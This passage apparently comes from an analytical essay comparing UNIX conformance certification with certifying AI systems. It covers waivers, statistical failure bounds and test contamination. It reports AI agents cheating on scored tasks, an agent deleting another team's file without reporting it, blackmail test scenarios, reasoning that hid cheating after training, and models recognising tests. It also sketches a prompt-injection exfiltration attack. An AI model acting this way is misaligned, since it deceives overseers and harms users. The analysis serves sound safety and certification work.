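| Test Suite Deficiency | The test is wrong | Any supplier using that version of the suite | Permanently for that version |
| Temporary waiver | The product is wrong, but the fault is minor | The supplier that applied | 12 months |

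The Open Group's *Problem Report 2744 Details* (2022) describes a December 2022 dispute over a UNIX 95 test of `dd`, a command that copies data. The test interrupts `dd` while it is running in the background and expects it to exit with an error status. To make the interruption work, the test first resets the way the system handles interrupts. The supplier argued that the specification allowed this reset to have no effect. The reviewer found that Version 4 of the Single UNIX Specification requires the reset to work, but that the wording of Versions 1 to 3 could support the supplier's reading. The Open Group granted a permanent Interpretation, so the behaviour can be correct in a UNIX 95 system even though it would be a fault in a UNIX V7 system.

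*Test Suite Deficiencies.* Five tests of `at`, a command that schedules jobs, used 10:15 on 5 January 2025 as an example of a future date. Once that date had passed, the tests failed regardless of what the product did. *Problem Report 2766 Details* (2025) records that a supplier pointed this out in April 2025 and that The Open Group agreed the next day that the tests were at fault. After such a ruling, testers must still run the tests, and only failures caused by the fault are excused.

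Temporary waivers cover only a limited number of errors that have a negligible effect on whether programs can move between systems or work together. The supplier must make the details available to customers and ship a correction within the 12-month waiver period. It cannot get a second waiver for an identical failure, and a competitor with the same fault gets a waiver only for the rest of the original period.

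In August 2024, one system occasionally failed to create files when the disk was almost full, which left 21 tests unresolved (The Open Group, *Problem Report 2759 Details*, 2024). The Open Group granted a waiver until 12 August 2025. A week later it granted another, until 19 August, after a different test showed a fault described in the same words (The Open Group, *Problem Report 2762 Details*, 2024). The Open Group therefore seems to apply its limits to each failed test and not to the underlying fault.

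By April 2025 the reference numbers in The Open Group's index had reached 1,438 for Test Suite Deficiencies, 298 for permanent Interpretations, 132 for temporary ones, 141 for waivers and 701 for refusals. The index also covers related marks, and the numbering may have gaps, but just over half of all disputes appear to have ended in a Test Suite Deficiency, meaning The Open Group accepted that the test was wrong. These tests check a specification far more precise than any account of how an AI model should behave, and The Open Group has had decades to correct them. An AI certifier should expect many of its own tests to be wrong too, and budget for people to examine complaints.

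### Who decides, and who can object

A technical expert assesses each request, and The Open Group then makes the decision, normally within 20 working days. The Open Group may also send the case to *anonymous review* by an expert group, usually the one that wrote or maintains the specification. The system removes the sections that name the supplier and product so that the experts judge only the technical question. The review takes 14 working days, during which the certification application is on hold.

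A supplier that is still dissatisfied can make a formal appeal. Under the 1998 licence, The Open Group forms a committee of three. One member is The Open Group's president or another employee, and one is a member of its board whom the supplier nominates. The third is an independent expert whom the supplier proposes and The Open Group accepts. If they cannot agree on an expert, the British Computer Society nominates one. The committee decides by majority, the two sides share the cost, and the supplier can still go to court.

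The right to appeal is a fair way to protect a supplier from an unreasonable refusal, but nobody can appeal when The Open Group grants a waiver. This gap is tolerable for UNIX because the people most affected are programmers, who can read about the fault and work around it. A lenient ruling on an AI system could hurt people who never bought it and have never heard of the certificate, so an AI scheme would need someone who could appeal on their behalf, such as a regulator or a consumer body.

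Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A UNIX problem report contains a few lines of test output, whereas a dispute about an AI system might depend on a long transcript, and experts who work with these models every day may recognise the model from its style.

### An indicator, not proof

Passing the tests indicates compliance but does not prove it, because "the coverage of any test suite is incomplete", as The Open Group admits in the 1998 licence.

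Some of the gaps were accidental. In one entry in The Open Group's index, a supplier complained that a test for the `command` utility "does not actually test the command utility". The Open Group accepted the complaint. Passing this test had therefore given no evidence that a product met the requirement the test was meant to check.

That error came to light because a supplier complained. Suppliers have a strong incentive to report a test that wrongly fails their product, but much less to report one that wrongly passes it. Under the 1998 licence, they are supposed to report any defect they notice in the standards or tests, but a supplier that has just passed has no reason to look for one. Complaints therefore tend to rid the suites of wrongful failures but not wrongful passes.

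AI testing would have the same bias. A developer would check every failed response for signs that the judge had misread it, and would probably find some, but would be unlikely to check the passes as carefully. An AI certification authority could correct for this by having people re-examine a random sample of passed responses and publishing how many should have failed.

Judging how strongly a finite set of passed tests supports claims about untested cases is a separate problem, and it is harder for learned systems than for operating systems.

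### Which AI faults could get a waiver

The Open Group's idea of a minor fault reflects the mark's purpose, which is portability. One waiver, in The Open Group's *Problem Report 1859 Details* (2003), covered "minor pixelization differences" in the drawing of rectangles. Other waivers in The Open Group's index excused a system that could let a program exceed its memory limit. That fault could count as minor because software written for other UNIX systems would mostly still run, even though memory limits help stop one program from leaving too little for others.

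An AI safety scheme would need another criterion, based on how much damage a fault can do before anyone notices and whether the damage can be undone. Under the rule from the previous section, an agent must not alter or delete files outside a named folder, and must stop and name the file if the task requires such a change. If the agent always stops but sometimes gives the wrong file name, the user sees the problem at once and loses a minute, so a 12-month waiver seems reasonable. A waiver would be wrong if the agent deleted the file, even rarely, because the user might not discover the loss for weeks.

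In a 2016 UNIX case, a supplier asked for a waiver because its system failed to reject the command `rm -r` on a path ending in "/../". The command deletes a directory and everything in it, and ".." stands for the directory one level up, so the fault could delete more than the user intended. The Open Group's *Problem Report 2677 Details* (2016) lists the request as rejected.

Frequency is a poor guide to whether an AI fault is minor. If a fault appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations but a particular phrase triggers it, anyone who learns the phrase can trigger it every time. UNIX suppliers have to give customers the technical details of a waiver, which helps programmers avoid the fault, but the same details about an AI fault could help attackers exploit it. The authority could publish only that the fault exists and how severe it is, and share how to trigger it with customers who need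 to defend themselves, but everyone else would have to trust the authority's judgement.

A waiver also relies on the supplier being able to fix the fault within a year. An AI developer has no faulty lines of code to correct. It can retrain the model or add a filter, but the fault may still appear in slightly different situations, and retraining may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The authority could reasonably ask the developer to show that a fix works in a trial before granting the waiver, and should then require it to rerun all the tests on the corrected model.

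Developers often replace a model within a year. If each new model could get its own waiver, a developer could carry the same fault forward indefinitely. The UNIX limit of one waiver per supplier for an identical failure is the right idea, but an AI authority would have to apply it to the type of harm. Otherwise a developer could claim that a failure was new because a slightly different prompt triggered it.

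I expect some faults would never qualify for a waiver, such as giving effective help with a biological weapon or switching off the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour.

A certification scheme does not need waivers. The Open Group's related programme for POSIX did not introduce them for minor system faults until May 2006, according to the group's *Problem Report 0031 Details* (2006). An AI scheme could likewise start without waivers and add them once its operators had enough experience to tell which faults are minor.

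### Rulings that can only loosen the rules

The Open Group promises that an Interpretation will never make conforming behaviour non-conforming, though it can make non-conforming behaviour conforming. This protects products that already have the mark, and under the 1998 licence an Interpretation must not harm the status of any registered product. Without this protection, a supplier could pass every test and later lose the mark because a competitor had asked about an ambiguous sentence.

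Over time, this rule pushes each ambiguous passage towards its most permissive reading. This does little harm for UNIX, because a programmer who learns that systems differ on some point can avoid relying on it.

With AI, the permissive reading may prove dangerous. Suppose a specification forbids an agent to send a user's private data to outsiders, and the authority rules that opening a web page does not count as sending. Researchers then discover that an attacker can hide instructions in a document that make the agent add the user's data to the end of a web address and open it, which lets the website's owner read the data in the server's logs. The authority would now want to count this as sending, but it could not do so under the UNIX rule because it has already accepted the behaviour.

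It could publish a new version of the specification, but that would not apply to agents already on the market. Under the 1998 licence, The Open Group lets suppliers keep renewing a product's registration even if the specification has changed, which is how products can still hold a UNIX 95 certificate today.

The Open Group can make the UNIX scheme stricter by making a new test compulsory. Products that are already registered must then pass it at their first annual renewal that falls at least nine months after the test becomes available. Two waivers in The Open Group's index concern products that failed a check newly added to the commands suite. In both cases the check exposed a fault, and the waiver gave the supplier a year to correct it.

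This timetable would be too slow for a dangerous fault. A product renewed just before the nine months were up would not have to pass the new test for almost 21 months, and a waiver could add another 12. The licence sets shorter deadlines once a supplier knows that its product does not conform, but a supplier that has not run the new test may not know. A new test also can't fail a product for behaviour that the specification, as interpreted, allows.

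Aviation regulators have a stronger power. When they find an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft they have already certified, they can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect or repair their aircraft by a deadline regardless of the original certificate.

AI developers could fairly object that, under such a power, they might spend months meeting a standard and then lose the mark over a danger nobody had foreseen. An AI scheme could limit that risk by keeping the UNIX rule for ordinary ambiguities, such as how an agent should format a warning, and allowing stricter rulings only where there is evidence of serious harm. A stricter ruling could take effect immediately but lapse after, say, 90 days unless an appeal committee confirmed it. The developer would keep the mark during that time if it switched off the affected feature.

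## What a finite set of tests shows about a learned system

The UNIX 98 suites contained roughly 24 tests for each interface, yet a function such as `open()` accepts an endless variety of file names. An engineer can still learn a great deal from two dozen tests because the code treats large classes of input alike. If a program calls `open()` to create a new file and one with that name already exists, the code that returns `EEXIST` works the same way whether the name is "report" or "invoice". One correct result is therefore good evidence about millions of other names. The same inference is much weaker for a language model, so an AI certificate needs a different basis.

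### The assumption behind a small test suite

Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* starts from an *exhaustive test set*, which contains every test that a specification implies. Under a few minimal assumptions about the program, it passes all of these tests if and only if it satisfies the specification. The set is usually infinite, so testers run only part of it. Gaudel treats each way of choosing that part as a further assumption about the program.

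One such assumption is the *uniformity hypothesis*. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes and assumes, for each class D:

> If the program gives a correct result for one input in D, it gives a correct result for every input in D.

A related assumption, the *regularity hypothesis*, is that results for small inputs also hold for large ones. A tester might assume that a function that handles every file name of up to ten characters also handles longer names. This assumption needs care because systems limit the length of names and return a separate error when a name exceeds the limit.

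Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) point out that stronger assumptions generally allow smaller test sets. The strongest possible assumption is that the program is correct, which requires no tests. Every practical suite falls between no tests and exhaustive testing, so a certificate based on tests always depends partly on what the certifier assumed.

The theory also needs a definition of conformance for systems that exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings. Tretmans, in *Testing Concurrent Systems*, uses a relation called *ioco*, short for input-output conformance:

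> i ioco s if and only if, for every σ in Straces(s): out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Here i is the product, s is the specification, and Straces(s) is the set of all histories σ of inputs, outputs and silences that the specification allows. The set out(s after σ) contains the outputs that the specification allows next, and out(i after σ) contains those the product can produce. The product conforms if, after every such history, it produces only outputs that the specification allows. Silence counts as an output, so a product that hangs when the specification requires a reply does not conform.

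For example, suppose a program has created the lock file `/etc/ptmp` and calls `open()` again with the same flags. Apart from errors with other causes, the allowed set contains only `EEXIST`. A product that can report success here breaks the relation, even if it does so only once in a billion calls.

### Where the assumption fails for ordinary software

Timing faults, such as the race to create a lock file, violate the uniformity hypothesis even when the input never changes. Gaudel (2017) lists determinism among the assumptions a tester can feasibly make, and writes that there is "no sensible way" to test a system that might be "any demonic system". A race between threads is a mild case of this problem, because the tester does not control the order in which the processor runs them.

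The assumption also fails when the tester groups inputs into the wrong classes. Before Shellshock, a tester would reasonably have put all ordinary text values of an environment variable in one class, but testing a value such as "blue" could not have exposed the flaw.

With ordinary software, an engineer can look for such special cases in the code. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* recommends stating the assumptions behind a test suite, because they show where further proofs or tests would help. An engineer who had written down "bash treats all values alike" could have checked the part of bash that reads those values.

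### Why the assumption is weaker for a language model

Researchers cannot yet read a language model's numbers well enough to find where it treats similar requests differently. Experiments suggest that it often does.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. All the queries about one substance sought the same information, so a tester relying on uniformity would have put them in one class. The researchers measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and found that it varied widely. Some queries had a high chance of producing a telltale keyword such as "bleach" but were so rare that a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries would typically contain none of them.

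More recent findings are similar. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates of harmful output can show how sensitive a model is to changes in its input. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their results varied substantially with the source of the prompts.

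Even the same prompt may get different answers. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. Developers usually have the model pick among the likely tokens at random. Jones and colleagues found that queries a model usually refused could sometimes produce useful instructions after enough attempts. A tester who tried such a query once would probably have seen a refusal and recorded a pass.

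This makes the ioco definition almost useless for such a model. Unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens or filters the output, every text has some chance of appearing, including every forbidden one, so the model could not conform to a rule that forbids even one sentence. A usable standard therefore has to limit how often the model breaks a rule.

Users who search for failures create a further difficulty. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, includes competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In the November 2026 competition, the most resistant of 24 models broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts on the most resistant model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, success also depends on skill, and although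 Gray Swan counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages from 4,508 participants, only 1,179 participants succeeded at all. A failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers can do.

### A bound on the failure rate

A certifier can avoid relying on the uniformity hypothesis by choosing trials at random from real use and calculating how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

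Let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the formula to a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

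| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 990,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100,000 |
| 35,000 | 0.0086% | 8,600 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% (one in a billion) | 0.1, or one every ten days |

A system could therefore pass all 35,000 trials, about the number of tests behind the UNIX 98 mark, and still fail some 8,600 times a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the trials cannot establish that.

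A single failure does not have to end the process. With one failure in n trials, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a system that failed once in 35,000 trials would have a bound of 0.014%. If the developer then fixed the fault, the certifier would need new trials of the corrected model.

If a trial that produces a short text answer costs one cent, three million trials would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million. A leading developer could afford either. A trial in which an agent works for an hour would cost far more.

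The calculation is sound only if all of the following hold:

- The certifier draws the trials at random from the use that the certificate covers.
- The result of one trial neither affects nor predicts the result of another.
- Whoever judges the trials recognises every failure.
- The system behaves in the trials as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes afterwards.
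- The certifier fixes the number of trials in advance and counts every result.

The random draw is hard to achieve because a model that is not yet on sale has no record of customer use to sample. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on evaluations "someone built". Such a score depends on the evaluators' choice of questions as well as on the model.

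*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, offers a partial remedy. The researchers take past conversations with real users, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply, and check it for misbehaviour. A developer can then state the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter. This would suit a certificate well, because a wrong forecast would eventually be discovered. But a more capable model may attract new uses that the old conversations do not contain. Agents are the hardest to test this way, because the tester may have to reconstruct the files, websites and accounts that the earlier agent was working with.

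Test trials can lack independence without anyone noticing. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and runs each 350 times, for 35,000 trials. If some prompts nearly always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repetitions add almost no information. The tester has effectively sampled only 100 prompts, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, rather than the 0.0086% that 35,000 independent trials would give.

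Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models and recorded when they cheated to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A certifier who tested each agent alone could report a rate that was accurate for single agents but far too low for a company that runs hundreds of them together.

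Missed failures weaken the bound too. If the judge catches a share d of failures and misses the rest at random, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so catching only half the failures doubles the bound. A judge that cannot detect one type of failure is much worse, because no number of trials will reveal that type. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its measurements of cheating by AI agents as lower bounds, because the language model that looks for cheating may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection can also be unreliable, so it uses tasks with planted opportunities to cheat that a program can detect automatically. This makes the count of planted cheats more trustworthy, but an agent may also find a way to cheat that nobody planted.

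### The limit that aviation met first

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for flight-critical equipment is a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still need 3,400 years.

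In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. They also found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs still require excessive testing.

Redundancy does not solve the problem either. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 flights, both will fail together once in ten billion flights only if their failures are independent. Programmers often find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail together more often than that. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

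AI developers make a similar argument when they add a second model to monitor the first. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses one case of misbehavior in 100 in testing. The rate of undetected misbehavior is one in a million only if the monitor does as well on the agent's own failures. Two models trained on similar data may well share a blind spot. A certifier should therefore test the agent and monitor together rather than accept a figure obtained by multiplying their separate rates.

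Safety engineers have largely accepted the limit. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

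AI systems are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once, whereas a flight takes ten hours. For many text tasks, it is realistic to bound the failure rate at one in a million requests. That bound would be useful for faults such as wrong refunds, but inadequate for helping someone build a biological weapon, where even one failure in 100 million requests might be too many.

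### Forecasting failures that are too rare to sample

Jones and colleagues tried to get more out of a small test set by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
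4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to estimate the riskiest query among n, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query among 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a recipe for a poison, and the riskiest among 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If the line holds, the number halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query among 10,000 has a one-in-100 chance and the riskiest among 100,000 has a one-in-ten chance. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no recipe.

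For the chemical and biological queries, the researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the riskiest query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and underestimated it 34% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of thousands. Such forecasts can warn a developer that a problem is likely, but they are too erratic to include in a certificate.

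The researchers also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They tested forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking predictions about billions of queries would have been too expensive.

Several 2026 methods instead steer the sampling towards failures and then correct for the bias. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes one that alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. The researchers sample from that version and reduce each answer's weight according to how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method needs access to the model's internals,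 so an outside certifier could use it only with the developer's help.

Errors cluster in certain inputs, so the algorithm in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs those are and concentrates on them. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the error rate. At an error rate of 0.01%, random sampling would need about 100 million trials for the same precision.

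Eshra and colleagues work towards the rare event in stages. They might find prompts whose answers are among the longest 10%, then search near those prompts for the 10% with the longest answers, and so on. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But the prompts came from an artificial random process, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates for real use.

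Each of these methods reduces the number of trials by adding an assumption, much as Bernot and colleagues described for ordinary software. The staged search assumes that failures become gradually more severe, so it could easily miss a model that behaves normally until it sees one particular phrase. The steered model may produce the wrong sort of harmful answer. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which compares ways of generating realistic examples of rare behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until enough real examples turn up and then training the model on them. Certifiers could already use these techniques to decide where to look, but should base the published bound on ordinary random trials.

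### Publishing a rate instead of a pass

A certificate could report rates like those in Gray Swan's results from December 2026, instead of a pass. Gray Swan's test of *reward hacking* measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's tracker with those in Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

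| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Under the UNIX rule that every failure must be excused, all eight agents would fail, and a buyer would not learn that one cheats almost 80 times as often as another. A pass mark of 5% would hide the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The certifier would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A cautious certifier would compare the upper end with the limit and refuse the certificate until more trials had narrowed the range.

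Repeating the same scenarios more times would not reduce the uncertainty enough. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, the share of all scenarios in which it reliably cheats could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Gray Swan's researchers also wrote the scenarios, so the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a customer's agent will cheat.

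An average can also hide how much damage each failure does. In one run Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A certificate should give separate rates for failures like this and for harmless shortcuts.

### What mathematical proof can add

A proof can cover every input in a class, which no finite number of trials can do. In 2017, Stanford researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of small neural networks for an experimental system that prevents aircraft collisions. They proved that one network always advised a sharp right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, usually to prove that sufficiently small changes to the pixels of a given picture don't alter its label.

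These proofs work because engineers can write both the inputs and the required result as numbers. The program calculates the range of values each layer of the network can produce and checks that the final range contains no forbidden result. If the range is too wide to give an answer, the program splits the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

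Frontier language models are difficult to verify formally, partly because of their size and partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of "every request for help with a poison" or of "an answer that helps". Without such definitions there is no statement to prove, so better automated provers would not remove this obstacle. Recent research on language models instead offers probabilistic guarantees over a specified collection of prompts or conversations. Eshra and colleagues note that these guarantees are imprecise for rare failures. The guarantees also depend on the choice of prompts, just as the 3/n bound does.

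Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. For example, a developer may want to ensure that an agent never alters or deletes files outside a named folder. The developer could route every file operation through a small program that rejects any path outside the folder, and prove that this program is correct. The rule would then hold whatever the model wrote, provided that the operating system and hardware worked as assumed and the agent had no other way to reach the disk. The program would not stop the agent from entering a false figure in a spreadsheet inside the folder.

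## When a system is trained on the test or recognises it

A UNIX supplier can have the tests long before it applies for certification. The Open Group licenses its test suites for in-house use, typically for ten years, and markets them for developing conformant products as well as for demonstrating conformance. The supplier's engineers run a suite, fix whatever fails and rerun it until everything passes.

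An AI developer could use a published safety test the same way, but a pass would then be much weaker evidence of safety. Some models can also recognise tests they have never seen, and may then behave differently.

### Why open tests do little harm in UNIX certification

Suppose a test checks that `open()` returns `EEXIST` when a file already exists. An engineer who corrects the function to pass the test makes it do what the contract requires, including for file names the test doesn't use. A supplier could instead write code that recognises the test's file names and returns the right error only for those, but that would usually be more work than implementing the function properly, and it would breach the supplier's warranty.

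Openness also improves the tests, because suppliers can run and study them and find faulty ones. Other people can also reuse them. According to its *Test Suite Downloads*, The Open Group developed 97% of the first runtime certification tests for the Linux Standard Base, a common specification for Linux distributions.

Open tests are more misleading when they only sample a requirement. For example, `open()` must check for a file and create it in one indivisible step. If a test shows that two threads sometimes both succeed in creating the same file, an engineer might shorten the gap between the check and the creation. The test may then pass every time although the fault is only rarer, and colleagues no longer have a failed result to lead them to it.

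Most AI safety tests sample a wider property in this way. One well-known test involves a fictional company executive called Kyle. The model learns that he is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test is useful only if a model that declines to blackmail him will also behave well in situations that nobody wrote a test for.

### Training towards the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test result can stop predicting behaviour outside the test. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model behaved well. They later tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and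 the model gives advice.

| Extra training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the bad act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

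The last two models do equally well on this test, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covered a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training towards the test risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without reducing misalignment much.

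The same thing happened with models that Anthropic sold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was not, both had blackmail rates near zero, so a certifier that relied on the blackmail test would have given them the same mark. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

Direct training still makes sense for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to break its rules), which is the example Kutasov and colleagues give. The requirement that an agent not alter files outside a named folder may also be narrow enough, because training the agent on thousands of varied folder tasks would cover nearly the whole requirement. A certifier could ask developers to disclose any training on cases that resemble the tests, and rely more on separate audits for broad requirements.

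Training can also spoil the evidence a certifier would use to notice a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), cheating-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

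This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. An auditor who counted suspicious phrases would have recorded a large improvement in a model that was cheating more. A standard should therefore not set a pass mark for how innocent a model's reasoning looks, because that would give developers a reason to train models to look innocent.

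### Questions that leak into the training data

A developer can also train on a test without meaning to. Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, where published test questions often appear with their answers. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

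Testers can estimate the size of this effect by writing new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models at the time hardly dropped. Leaked questions therefore don't always inflate a score much, and a certifier has to check each model to find out whether they have.

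Safety tests can leak in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it. A certifier testing a new model cannot choose one that was trained before the scenario was published. If the training data included articles about the scenario, the model may have learned both what a good answer looks like and that the situation is a test.

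### A certified car that recognised its test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that had passed the official emissions test and held government certificates. The test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Software in the car recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

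In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars while driving them and found that the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory test. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to recognise the test and reduce emissions during it. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed every time.

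People at Volkswagen wrote the software that made its cars behave differently in emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge those responsible. A language model may behave differently in a test without any such code and without anyone intending it. It may have learned during training to recognise tests and respond to them differently, and its developer may not know. Punishing deliberate deception might deter a carmaker, but a certification scheme for AI also has to measure differences in behaviour that nobody planned.

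### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an article by the Chinese news site ifeng on findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Anthropic's own figure is lower because Anthropic measures something narrower. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus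 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

The problem extends beyond American developers. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

These figures can greatly weaken a clean result. If a system passes 35,000 random trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.0086%. If awareness of the test affected its choices in 43% of the trials and the certifier discards those, about 20,000 remain and the bound rises to 0.015%. If awareness affected 96% of the trials, only 1,400 would remain and the bound would be 0.21%, about 25 times the original. Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only if the certifier can identify the affected trials and the others still represent ordinary use.

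### Whether recognition makes a model look better or worse

Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

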